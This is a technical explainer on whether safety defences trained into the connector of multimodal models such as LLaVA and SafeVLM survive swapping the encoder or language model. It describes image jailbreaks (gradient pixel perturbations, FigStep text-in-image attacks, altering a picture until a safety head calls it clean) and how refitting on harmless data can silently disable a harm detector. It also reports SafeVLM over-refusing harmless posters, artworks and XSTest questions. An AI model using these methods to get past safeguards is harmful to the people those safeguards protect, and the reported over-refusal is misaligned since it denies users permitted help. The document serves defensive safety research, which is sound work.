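# Does safety trained into a connector module survive changes to the encoder or the language model?

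## How a connector joins an encoder to a language model, and what survival would mean

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound as well as text. Developers often build one by joining an existing encoder, which turns an image into a list of feature vectors, to an existing language model, which generates text. A small trained module called the connector, also known as a projector or adapter, links the two. Because images reach the language model through the connector, some researchers have put safety training there. Developers often replace encoders and language models, and they would like to keep that protection when they do. Whether they can depends on how closely the three parts are matched to each other.

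### One image through a LLaVA-style model

LLaVA, the open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is the usual example, and most of the connector defences discussed below start from it. Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, the image measures 336 by 336 pixels, and CLIP divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. CLIP turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers (Zhao, Li and colleagues, *Q-MLLM*, 2025). It also produces one vector for the whole image, which LLaVA-style models normally discard.

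The language model cannot take these vectors as they are. It represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of fixed width, and in Vicuna-7B, the language model of LLaVA-1.5, that width is 4,096. The connector converts one width into the other. The first LLaVA used a single matrix. Version 1.5 uses two layers with a smooth nonlinear function, GELU, between them; *OnceSelect* (2026) gives the dimensions as 1,024 in and 4,096 out, with features from CLIP's next-to-last layer. The connector handles each patch separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 come out. The model puts them in one sequence with the vectors for the user's words, and the language model generates its answer from the whole sequence. In symbols:

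y = L(C(E(x)), t)

Here x is the image, t the user's text, E the encoder, C the connector, L the language model and y the answer. E(x) is a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns, and C(E(x)) has 576 rows and 4,096 columns. The two layers of C have about 21 million weights, roughly 0.3% of the language model's seven billion. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller share, about 0.007%, when they joined a 400-million-parameter encoder to the 743-billion-parameter language model GLM-5.2 through a 50-million-parameter connector.

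Training usually runs in two stages. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, with Qwen2-7B in place of Vicuna. In the first stage, only the connector trains, on 558,000 examples, with the weights of the encoder and the language model frozen. In the second, the connector and the language model train together on 665,000 instruction examples, with the encoder still frozen. The first stage teaches the connector to produce vectors from which the language model can reconstruct a caption, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The error used to correct the connector therefore passes back through one particular language model. In the second stage, the language model also adapts to the connector, so each ends up fitted to the other.

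Some developers skip that mutual adjustment by training the connector alone, as Lee and colleagues did when they kept the language model frozen throughout. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, found that this gave strong results on 3D objects, whereas joint training made the language model's existing abilities drift. A developer who later replaces a frozen language model loses only a stock copy, but replacing a jointly trained one also discards the adjustments it made to work with the connector.

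Another connector, the Q-Former from the BLIP-2 model, uses a fixed set of learned query vectors that gather information from the patches by attention, so the number of output vectors does not depend on the number of patches. Flamingo adds cross-attention layers inside the language model, which let the text representations draw on image features at several depths. The formula above does not describe Flamingo well because part of the connector lies inside L. Moving such a connector to a new language model means deciding which of that model's layers should receive it.

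### Why safety training on text may miss images

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with text. Text enters the model as a choice from a finite list of token vectors, but image vectors can take any value. An attacker can therefore adjust pixels by tiny amounts, following the gradient toward a harmful answer, which is much harder to do with words. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls the visual input a weak link for this reason. Image vectors also start out far from text vectors. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the average image vector and the average text vector at the input (1 would mean the same direction). It rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) argues that safety learned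 from text fails on images because image and text vectors are poorly aligned in the layers where the safety mechanism activates.

Training a language model to handle images can also damage the safety it already had. According to *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), this adaptation significantly alters weights in safety-related layers, and the model then gives harmful responses to text-only requests too.

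The gap is large in practice. When Zhao and colleagues showed ordinary multimodal models harmful pictures and asked for a description, the models' defences worked in only about 1% of cases. Attackers can also perturb a harmless picture and attach it to a harmful request, or write the request into the picture as text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) notes that the last method, FigStep, exploits the encoder's ability to read text.

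### Defences in the connector

The connector is an attractive place for a defence because it is small and the rest of the system can stay as it is. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the connector to save the compute that adversarially training the entire model would take. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) adds a second connector beside the first, so the original keeps its weights and everything it learned. A follow-up, *PSA-VLM* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports that training the safety modules took about 4 GPU-hours (four GPUs for about an hour), while fine-tuning the language model took about 64 (eight GPUs for about eight hours).

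Some evidence suggests that the connector affects safety directly. In *SPA-VL* (2024), safety training that included the connector produced better results on tests with images than training the language model alone, and similar results on text. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that with a frozen language model, whatever the connector conveys acts like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger prompt can override it, so any behavioural guarantee trained into the connector "is weak". They present this as a limitation of their design and did not test it.

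Connector defences come in three kinds:

- An invariance defence trains the connector to give nearly the same output for a clean image and a perturbed one, so that C(E(x + δ)) stays close to C(E(x)) for any small perturbation δ. The method is adversarial training: find the perturbation within a set limit that causes the largest error, then adjust the weights to reduce that error. Lu and colleagues' projector training belongs here.
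- A detector defence adds a part that classifies the input and can reject it before the language model answers. Zhao and colleagues' Q-MLLM does this.
- A signal defence passes the language model a cue, s, and relies on it to refuse. The formula becomes y = L(C(E(x)), s, t). SafeVLM, the system of Liu, Nie and colleagues, is the main example.

The designs alone suggest different weak points. An invariance defence depends on how the encoder responds to a perturbation. A detector can classify an input without the language model, but a new encoder may produce features unlike those it was trained on. A signal defence needs both an encoder similar to the one it was trained with and a language model that responds correctly to the cue. A detector outside the model avoids these dependencies. *VLMShield* (2026) describes one with its own feature extractor, which can be placed in front of any multimodal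 model without retraining that model.

Papers usually measure these defences by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Some report a defence success rate instead, where higher is safer. The figures also depend on how the answers are judged. Lu and colleagues used classifiers based on LLaVA and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, so their rates are not directly comparable.

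### Two kinds of swap

In a drop-in swap, the developer replaces the encoder or the language model and keeps the connector's weights unchanged. The system becomes L(C(E′(x)), t) with a new encoder E′, or L′(C(E(x)), t) with a new language model L′. In a refitted swap, the developer also trains the connector, or a layer beside it, to fit the new part.

Sometimes a new encoder or language model cannot work with the existing connector because their dimensions don't match. A connector that expects 1,024 numbers per patch cannot accept 768, and one that outputs 4,096 cannot feed a language model of width 2,560. *LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives this mismatch as one of two reasons why developers retrain the usual connector for each new language model. The other is that the features follow a different distribution.

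That second problem remains even when the widths match. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B both use vectors of width 2,560. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemma's input vectors with Qwen's for the tokens the two vocabularies share. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 78.73% to about 49%, no better than guessing. The same 2,560 positions hold different information in the two models. The typical length of a token vector also varied 78-fold across the study's six language models.

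Refitting can take several forms. *VPGTrans* (2023), an early study of moving BLIP-2-style visual modules between language models, uses a two-stage transfer procedure. Lee and colleagues took a connector trained for the encoder's original language model, fitted a linear map (plus an offset) between that model's token vectors and the new model's, and folded the map into the connector's last layer. For the Qwen3 models, the map left a relative squared error of 0.77 to 0.89, where a map that output only zeros would score 1. It gave the connector a rough starting point for ordinary training.

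Liao and colleagues changed the connector itself so that it outputs a weight for each of 19,200 common tokens. The image vector is the weighted sum of the language model's own vectors for those tokens. The same weights work whatever the width of those vectors, so the connector can move to a new language model without repeating its first training stage. It still goes through the second stage with the new model, so this is also a refitted swap.

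### What would count as survival

A swap can leave the model working without leaving the defence working, so it takes three separate tests to establish survival.

After a change to the encoder or language model, the system must still describe ordinary pictures and answer questions about them. Without this check, a broken system can look safe. If the language model cannot interpret the connector's output, it will not describe a harmful picture, so the attack success rate on such pictures falls for a reason unrelated to the defence.

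The next test is how well the defence stops old attacks, meaning those built against the original combination. A good result is easy to misread if the encoder has changed, because old attack images may fail against a new encoder even with no defence in place. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested perturbed images on versions of LLaVA that had different encoders but the same language model. The images transferred well between related encoders and poorly between unrelated ones. Running the old attack images through the new combination with an ordinary connector would show whether they fail without the defence.

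The hardest test uses attacks remade for the new combination, with gradients computed through the new parts, as an attacker who knew about the swap would do. Remaking matters most for pixel perturbations. FigStep does not depend on any one model's gradients, so the same images remain a fair test after a swap.

### The state of direct transplant tests

Five searches of the preprint literature found no test in which a safety-trained connector was moved, with its weights unchanged, to another encoder or language model. The searches did not cover the wider web, so an unpublished or informally published test may exist.

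The defence papers provide a different kind of evidence, from retraining a defence on new models. Lu and colleagues trained their defence separately on LLaVA, Bunny and mPLUG-Owl2. Zhao and colleagues built versions of Q-MLLM with Llama 2, with Llama 3 and on the InstructBLIP architecture. The Korean institute ETRI put a detector called the Visual Guard Module into both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). These results make it more likely that a method will work on the next model, but they do not show that weights trained with one model protect another. Arguments from a defence's design, like those above about weak points, are weaker evidence still, because nobody has measured the outcome.

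There is evidence that a connector's ordinary function can survive a change of language model. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) made a smaller stand-in for the language model Llama-3B by replacing eleven of its later layers with one. They trained an encoder and connector with the stand-in, then attached both, unchanged, to the full model. On POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects a picture contains, the score rose from 70.4% with the stand-in to 80.1% with the full model. An encoder and connector trained with the full model from the start scored 81.7%.

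In a control run, they also let some of the stand-in's early layers change during training. The score with the stand-in was higher, at 84.4%, but it fell to 22.3% after the move. The two language models had the same width and a common origin, yet changing those early layers was enough to make the connector work poorly with the second model. LLaVA-style systems also change the language model in their second training stage, so a connector fitted to one fine-tuned version might not suit another version of the same model.

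Kielian and colleagues tested moving a connector between separately trained language models, using speech instead of images. They trained the connector to link a frozen speech encoder to one language model, then placed a linear layer, or bridge, between the connector and a second language model. Bridges fitted only on text or token vectors failed, with 0.00% of 628,167 decoded utterances having a word error rate below 50%. A bridge fitted on the connector's own outputs worked. In the best case, the word error rate on clean recordings was 3.22% in the second language model, against 3.24% in the first. This was a refitted swap, because the bridge needed recordings with transcripts and training through the second model.

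When the researchers tried the successful bridges on a connector from a different speech encoder, 14 of 16 combinations failed completely, but a bridge fitted on both connectors' outputs worked for both. If safety cues behave the same way, a bridge fitted only on harmless pictures could carry over ordinary descriptions but lose the cue that a picture is dangerous. No experiment has checked this, but it is a reason to include harmful images when refitting a defended connector and to test on them separately afterwards.

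## A worked example: how a swap can break a connector's safety

A toy model that represents each picture with two numbers shows how refitting the connector could preserve a system's descriptions but lose its ability to recognize danger. The figures don't describe a real system, and the conclusions are inferred from a design, not measured.

The old encoder turns each picture into a pair of numbers (c, h). The content number c is 1 for an outdoor scene and −1 for an indoor one, and the harm number h is 1 for a harmful picture and 0 for a harmless one. The connector passes c to the language model. It also contains a detector defence, which rejects a picture when h exceeds 0.5 and makes no mistakes with the old encoder.

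### A drop-in swap of the encoder

The new encoder carries the same information in different coordinates. It outputs R(c, h), where

R = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]]

R is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Its first output is 0.6c − 0.8h and its second is 0.8c + 0.6h. The transpose Rᵀ reverses the rotation, so no information is lost.

Separately trained networks can differ in a similar way. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained a network that compresses each picture of a handwritten digit into two numbers. Each run arranged the digits differently, but the distances between them stayed about the same. CLIP's training doesn't fix the coordinates either, because it depends only on dot products between image and text vectors, which don't change when both sets rotate together. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal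 Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) report that a single rotation, possibly with a reflection, roughly aligns separately trained encoders of this type.

After the swap, the connector still treats the second number as harm:

| Picture | Old encoder | New encoder | Detector after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, outdoor | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | rejects it, wrongly |
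| Harmless, indoor | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | accepts it |
| Harmful, outdoor | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | rejects it |
| Harmful, indoor | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | accepts it, wrongly |

The detector now separates outdoor from indoor pictures and detects harm no better than chance. It would still get a perfect score on a safety test made up of harmful outdoor pictures. In ordinary use, though, the system rejects every harmless outdoor picture, so a developer would probably notice the fault and refit.

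### Refitting on harmless pictures

Suppose the developer inserts a two-by-two matrix A between the new encoder and the old connector, whose weights stay frozen. Training adjusts A until its output matches the old encoder's output for the same picture. Every training picture is harmless, which is realistic. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned web images, among the common datasets for aligning images with language. *Conceptual 12M* (2021) explains that its makers filtered out offensive images and adult text.

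Write e₁ for (1, 0) and e₂ for (0, 1). The old encoder represents a harmless picture as ce₁. The new encoder represents it as cu, where u = Re₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The squared error for that picture is

|A(cu) − ce₁|² = c²|Au − e₁|²

The error is zero exactly when Au = e₁. That condition determines what A does along u and nothing else. The new encoder puts harm along the perpendicular direction v = Re₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), where the training pictures have no component. Every perfect solution therefore has the form

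A = e₁uᵀ + bvᵀ

where b can be any pair of numbers. The squared entries of A add up to 1 + |b|², so the smallest solution has b = 0:

A = e₁(Re₁)ᵀ = [[0.6, 0.8], [0, 0]]

Gradient descent finds this solution if A starts at zero. Each update is an error multiplied by uᵀ, so no update changes A along v. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, proves the general result for gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. It also shows that penalizing large weights leads to the same solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

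Applied to any picture, the refitted layer gives

AR(c, h) = e₁e₁ᵀRᵀR(c, h) = (c, 0)

The refitted connector recovers the content exactly, even for harmful pictures, but its harm output is always zero, so the detector never fires. For example, the new encoder represents the harmful indoor picture as (−1.4, −0.2), and the connector maps this to (−1, 0), the same output as for a harmless indoor picture. Refitting on harmless data can therefore restore usefulness without restoring safety. A developer who tested only harmless pictures would conclude that the refit had worked, because ordinary accuracy is perfect and the false rejections have gone.

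But the starting weights matter. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient updates to a linear feature layer leave its response unchanged in directions perpendicular to the training data. If A starts as the identity matrix, which passes features through unaltered, it outputs (c − 0.8h, 0.6h) after training. A harmful picture then has a harm reading of 0.6, and the detector fires. It fires only because the rotation is less than 60 degrees. The reading equals the cosine of the rotation angle, so at 60 degrees or more it would not exceed the threshold.

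Real networks show a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar data. Across ten tests, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar data, while training only its last layer gave 83%. On data from a different source, fine-tuning the whole network gave 59% and training only the last layer gave 66%.

### What repairs the refit

Adding one harmful picture, the indoor one, with the old encoder's output (−1, 1) as its target is enough to repair the two-number model. The new encoder represents this picture as −u + v, so A must now satisfy both Au = e₁ and Av = e₂. Only A = Rᵀ does, and with this A the detector is again correct on all four pictures.

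With a penalty on large weights, one harmful picture among thousands would not be enough. Let p be the share of harmful pictures in the refitting data, with indoor and outdoor scenes equally common among them, and let λ be the strength of the penalty relative to the average squared error. The best A then gives a content reading of c/(1 + λ) and a harm reading of hp/(p + λ). If p and λ are both 0.01, the content reading shrinks by 1% and the harm reading by half, so a harmful picture gets a reading of exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. Raising the harmful share to 5% with the same λ raises the reading to 0.83.

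The targets must also contain information about harm. If the developer trains on captions that mention only whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, the error doesn't depend on the second row of A, so including harmful pictures doesn't correct that row. The old encoder's outputs and correct labels for the detector both work as targets.

Harmless photographs may supply some of the missing information, because a picture of a kitchen knife or stage blood might have a small harm reading instead of zero. The same formula then applies, with p replaced by the average of h², so harmless pictures with typical readings of 0.1 help as much as a 1% share of harmful ones would. A real refit on harmless data might therefore weaken a detector without disabling it.

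Another remedy is to restrict A to rotations. In two dimensions, a rotation that sends u to e₁ must also send v to e₂, so harmless pictures are enough to determine A. If reflections are allowed too, A might instead send v to −e₂, and harmful pictures would get negative readings. Gupta and colleagues fitted a map restricted in this way on photographs of some pet breeds, and it also worked on the breeds they had left out. Less restricted maps matched the images more closely but transferred poorly to text. The experiment did not involve harmful pictures.

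The closest measured parallel is a study of audio models. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned these models on harmless recordings while keeping the encoders frozen. The attack success rate on spoken harmful requests for one model, Kimi-Audio, rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests. Training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.38%.

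In the audio study, training changed the language model, which still detected harmful content internally but stopped refusing, whereas in the two-number model the refitted layer doesn't pass on the harm signal. Borderline examples also had the opposite effect. They help the refit because their targets record harm, but in the audio study their targets were ordinary answers, which Roh and colleagues think encouraged the model to comply with similar requests.

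### An invariance defence with a new encoder

An invariance defence can fail even when the coordinates stay the same. Suppose that a small change to the picture has two components, and the old encoder multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1. Its sensitivities are diag(10, 1), meaning a matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adversarial training finds the weak direction and gives the connector the weights diag(0.1, 1). The two together multiply every change by 1:

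diag(0.1, 1) × diag(10, 1) = diag(1, 1)

The worst-case gain (the largest ratio of output change to input change) is therefore 1. With an ordinary connector that passes features through unaltered, the gain would be 10. An attacker who can change the input by 0.05 can move the output by at most 0.05 with the defence and at most 0.5 without it.

Now replace the encoder with one whose sensitivities are diag(1, 10). The combination becomes

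diag(0.1, 1) × diag(1, 10) = diag(0.1, 10)

The worst-case gain is 10, the same as the new encoder would have with an ordinary connector. The defence still suppresses the first direction, but the new encoder's weakness is in the second.

Replaying old attacks would not reveal the failure. An attack built for the old encoder makes its whole change of 0.05 in the first direction. After the swap, it moves the output by only 0.005, a tenth as much as in the original defended system. An attack rebuilt for the new encoder uses the second direction and moves the output by 0.5.

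Refitting on clean pictures does not always help. If the pictures vary in both directions, matching the old encoder's outputs gives A = diag(10, 0.1) and brings the worst-case gain back to 1. If they vary only in the first direction, the result again depends on where A starts. If A starts at the identity matrix, training gives diag(10, 1) and the worst-case gain stays at 10. If A starts at zero, training gives diag(10, 0), which blocks the second direction and makes the worst-case gain 1. So a zero start, which disabled the detector, would protect the invariance defence, but it would also discard any useful information in the second direction.

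### A cue for a different language model

For a signal defence, the language model has to respond to the cue. Suppose the old language model refuses when its internal vector extends more than 0.5 along a direction r, where r has length 1. The connector writes the cue s = r, which gives a reading of 1, and the model refuses. A new language model has its own refusal direction, r′, so its reading is

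s · r′ = r · r′ = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. The new model refuses only if that angle is less than 60 degrees.

*SliceGPT* (2024) shows that rotating a transformer's internal vectors does not change its output if the weights are adjusted to match. Two language models can therefore perform equally well on text and still represent refusal with unrelated directions.

The typical cosine between unrelated directions follows from symmetry. If we choose coordinates so that r′ lies along the first axis, the cosine equals r₁, the first coordinate of r. The squares of r's D coordinates add up to 1, so if r is equally likely to point anywhere, each square averages 1/D. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√D, which for Vicuna-7B's 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines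 consistent with this, 0 ± 0.02, for random directions in Gemma-3 12B.

A reading of 0.016 is far below the threshold. Making the cue 64 times stronger would raise the typical reading to 1. But the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the stronger cue would push the model away from refusing. Almost all of the cue's length would also lie in directions that have other meanings in the new model.

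Related models can have refusal directions that match much more closely. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared two versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse by different methods. The cosine between their refusal directions was still 0.72 in the late layers. In the two-number model, a cue written for one version would read 0.72 in the other, enough for a refusal. Common ancestry does not guarantee such a match. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that adding a sibling model's refusal direction made Llama-3.1-8B Instruct refuse 98% of harmless prompts, while adding the direction from the base model the two share made it refuse only 8%.

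A fitted map can also help, even between models of different widths. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a linear map that transfers steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8B version. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour when added to its internal vectors. Using such a map to transfer a safety cue would be a refitted swap.

### Assumptions that real models may violate

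All four calculations assume linearity, but real encoders and the LLaVA-1.5 connector are nonlinear. After fitting the best rotation, Gupta and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 between matched image vectors, which leaves roughly 19% to 36% of their squared length unmatched. If the harm signal lies in that remainder, even a rotation fitted with harmful pictures might not recover it.

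The example also makes the content and harm directions perpendicular. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports similarities of about 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions of different concepts in pretrained image encoders, so they overlap slightly. If the harm direction had a cosine of 0.1 with the content direction, a connector refitted on harmless pictures would add a tenth of the harm signal to its content reading, and its harm reading would still be zero.

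The assumption that harm has a single direction is probably the least realistic one. Even refusal seems to need more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that removing one safety-related direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models cut refusals of some kinds of harmful request almost to zero, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. If violence and sexual content likewise have separate directions in an image encoder, refitting with violent pictures would repair the detector only for violence.

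## SafeVLM: a second projector that passes safety cues to the language model

SafeVLM is an early signal defence that Liu and colleagues built on LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2024. They reasoned that a language model with its own safety training would refuse to discuss a dangerous picture if it received a clear enough warning. So they kept LLaVA's encoder and original projector and added a second path that produces the warning.

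### The added parts

The second path has three trainable parts:

- The safety projector is a second connector. It receives the same encoder features as the original one. Its design comes from Honeybee, a projector built to pick up local detail.
- The safety tokens are two sets of 64 vectors, each 4,096 numbers wide to match Vicuna's token vectors. One set joins the original projector's output and the other joins the safety projector's output.
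- The safety head is a classifier that estimates what kind of risk a picture carries and how serious it is.

The head works by cross-attention. Vectors for the user's text determine how much weight each vector from the safety projector receives, and the head classifies the weighted average. If G is the safety projector and s₂ the set of tokens beside it, then

a = Attention(t, [s₂; G(E(x))])

type = softmax(W₁a), level = softmax(W₂a)

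where softmax turns scores into probabilities. There are six types of risk: politics, illegal content (which includes pornography), insults and bullying, unfair bias, privacy and misleading content. There are three levels of risk, plus a label for clean pictures.

The head's result determines which short text the system adds to the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues printed these texts in their follow-up paper, where they renamed the design PSA-VLM. The lowest-level text contains a warning that the image may contain a certain risk and a request for caution. The middle-level text usually also includes permission to refuse. The highest-level text contains an instruction to refuse and the opening words of the refusal. An operator can switch off one category without retraining, for example to let the model read CAPTCHAs.

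The warning reaches the language model in two forms, as words and as vectors. The head classifies the picture, and its result is added as ordinary text. The tokens are vectors that have meaning only in the model they were trained with. In the published equations they are the same for every picture, so they can't mark a particular picture as dangerous. They work more like a standing instruction to watch for danger. The safety projector's output and the added text do change from picture to picture.

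### Two stages of training

In stage I, the encoder and language model stay frozen and only the added parts train. Liu and colleagues used about 11,000 pairs of risky pictures and questions, sorted by risk type and level, and about 3,000 clean examples. The training error has terms for the risk type, the risk level and the language model's answer. The answer term matters if the language model is later swapped, because it fits the tokens to the original model from the start, as ordinary connector training does.

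In stage II, Liu and colleagues froze the added parts and trained the language model on about 100,000 mostly clean examples so that it would learn to use the new inputs. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

In stage I, the head classified risks best with about 3,000 clean pictures, and its accuracy fell when more were added. But general ability kept improving. The score on MME, a test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,326 with 1,000 clean pictures to 1,471 with 3,000 and 1,669 with 40,000.

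### Safety scores

The main test was RTVLM, a set of adversarial questions about pictures. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 10, with higher scores for safer answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 6.39, compared with 8.18 for SafeVLM and 8.26 for SafeVLM with LoRA. Liu and colleagues report the 8.18 as "without unfreezing the LLM", so it comes from stage I. In the follow-up, they say stage I is enough for most purposes.

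The largest gain was on questions about celebrities, from 4.38 to 9.04. Only the score for the racial category fell, from 7.03 to 6.83, and with LoRA it rose to 7.33.

The change was much greater on pornographic pictures, where LLaVA scored 1.19 and SafeVLM 7.49. Under the scoring guide, 1 or 2 means the model engaged directly with the content, and 7 or 8 means it refused correctly without giving reasons. Adding LoRA lowered the score to 6.82. The head identified both the type and the level of these pictures with 99% accuracy. Across all four test sets, it averaged 94% for type and 96% for level. It was least accurate at identifying the type of cyberbullying pictures, at 86%, and the safety score for those pictures rose only from 5.67 to 6.43.

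These figures probably overstate the gain on unfamiliar attacks, because Liu and colleagues trained SafeVLM on 80% of RTVLM and tested it on the remaining 20%. The comparison with LLaVA may also be uneven, because LLaVA's jailbreak score probably covers all 22 items in that RTVLM category, while SafeVLM's probably covers only the four or five held out for testing. LLaVA scored 7.14, which can't be the average of four or five whole numbers but is the rounded average of 22 that add up to 157.

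The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4V scored the answers on pornography, politics and cyberbullying, and it was also one of the models compared on RTVLM, where it averaged 7.92, below SafeVLM. Two human experts compared answers to 100 sampled questions and also rated SafeVLM safer than LLaVA. But automated judges can disagree widely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, had three models judge LLaVA-1.5-7B on one benchmark. The average attack success rate was 79.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, 91.2% with GPT-4o and 94.0% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

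Liu and colleagues didn't test SafeVLM on pictures with small adversarial perturbations, and they acknowledge that sophisticated attacks might defeat it. Ye and colleagues point out that training only the projector and language model leaves the encoder without defences of its own. SafeVLM has the same weakness, and an attacker could try to alter a harmful picture until the head classified it as clean.

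### The cost to ordinary use

SafeVLM scored slightly higher than LLaVA on two general tests, MMBench (66.8 vs. 64.3) and SEEDBench (65.3 vs. 61.6), and slightly lower in total on MME (1,763 vs. 1,774).

The MME figure comes from a version with a looser filter. At first, SafeVLM refused many harmless MME questions. It treated film posters as deceptive advertising, nude artworks as pornography and pictures of code as jailbreak attempts. Its score for recognizing celebrities was 23 out of 200, and its total was 1,470. After Liu and colleagues loosened the filter, the celebrity score rose to 144. They published one set of safety scores without stating which filter they used, so the high safety scores and the mild loss of ability may come from different filter settings.

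SafeVLM also became more cautious with text. On XSTest, a set of questions that checks for excessive refusal, it answered fewer unsafe questions (7.5%, down from 26.5%) but also fewer safe ones (76.9%, down from 91.2%). It gave little protection against an attack that tells the model to begin its answer with agreement. That attack succeeded 78.3% of the time against LLaVA and 67.6% against SafeVLM.

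### Which part does the work

Liu and colleagues also tested versions without the head, the tokens or both:

| Parts included | RTVLM | Politics | Pornography | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.59 | 6.97 | 1.51 | 6.34 |
| Tokens only | 7.63 | 6.84 | 1.61 | 6.43 |
| Head only | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.64 | 7.15 |
| Both | 8.26 | 8.91 | 6.82 | 7.20 |

The tokens alone had almost no effect, and the head accounted for nearly all of the improvement on pornography. The head's result reaches the language model mainly as added text, so the text was probably the effective cue. Testing the head without the text would have shown whether this is right, but Liu and colleagues didn't report such a test.

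Much of the gain on RTVLM seems to have come from something other than the head and tokens. The version without either scored 7.59, which is 1.20 above ordinary LLaVA, and adding both raised the score by only 0.67. The bottom row matches SafeVLM with LoRA, so the version without the head and tokens presumably had a fine-tuned language model too. The extra 1.20 could come from training on RTVLM questions or from the difference in test items.

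Ordinary safety training does nearly as well. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on VLGuard, a set of safety examples, and added no new parts. The fine-tuned model scored 8.09 on RTVLM and 6.83 on pornography. SafeVLM's clearest advantage is that stage I achieves similar scores without changing the language model.

### The claim that it fits other models

Liu and colleagues wrote that their method could serve "as an adaptable module to various architectures", but every SafeVLM result in that paper comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The follow-up added four more combinations, including three based on MiniGPT-4, a multimodal model that uses BLIP-2's image encoder:

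| System | Language model | RTVLM | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 8.18 | 7.49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-13B | 8.40 | 8.37 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama-2-chat-7B | 8.05 | 8.79 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | 7.56 | 6.96 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 7.78 | 7.12 |

This evidence comes from retraining on a new model. Liu and colleagues describe no test in which they moved trained safety parts from one system to another. The parts could not have been moved directly to the 13B systems, because Vicuna-13B uses vectors of 5,120 numbers and the original tokens have 4,096. Llama-2-chat-7B and Vicuna-7B use vectors of the same width, so swapping the parts between those two MiniGPT-4 systems without retraining would have been easy to try.

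The follow-up also gives no scores for MiniGPT-4 without the safety parts, so the table can't show how much those parts helped. The table does suggest that the language model matters even after retraining. With the same encoder, Llama-2-chat-7B scored 1.83 points higher than Vicuna-7B on pornography. Llama-2-chat had much more safety training, which should help a defence that relies on the language model to refuse.

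### What a new encoder would break

The following predictions are inferences from the design. A new encoder could break the safety projector and the head, since both depend on the old encoder's feature coordinates. The head would then misclassify pictures, as the detector in the two-number model did. The system would add the wrong text as a result, so it might give no warning about a harmful picture or add an instruction to refuse a harmless one.

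Repeating stage I would take little compute, but it requires labelled harmful pictures. The main collection of political images is closed, and the pornography and cyberbullying sets are available only on application. A developer who had SafeVLM's weights but not its data might therefore refit on harmless pictures alone. The two-number model lost its harm signal when it was refitted that way.

### What a new language model would break

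A new language model would affect the tokens most. Stage I fitted them to the old model, and stage II trained the old model to use them. In an unrelated model they would probably point in directions that have nothing to do with risk, for the reason given by the cosine calculation above. The LoRA matrices from stage II would also be lost, because they modify the old model's weights. Judging by the published scores, neither loss would matter much, because the tokens added little and LoRA raised the RTVLM average by only 0.08.

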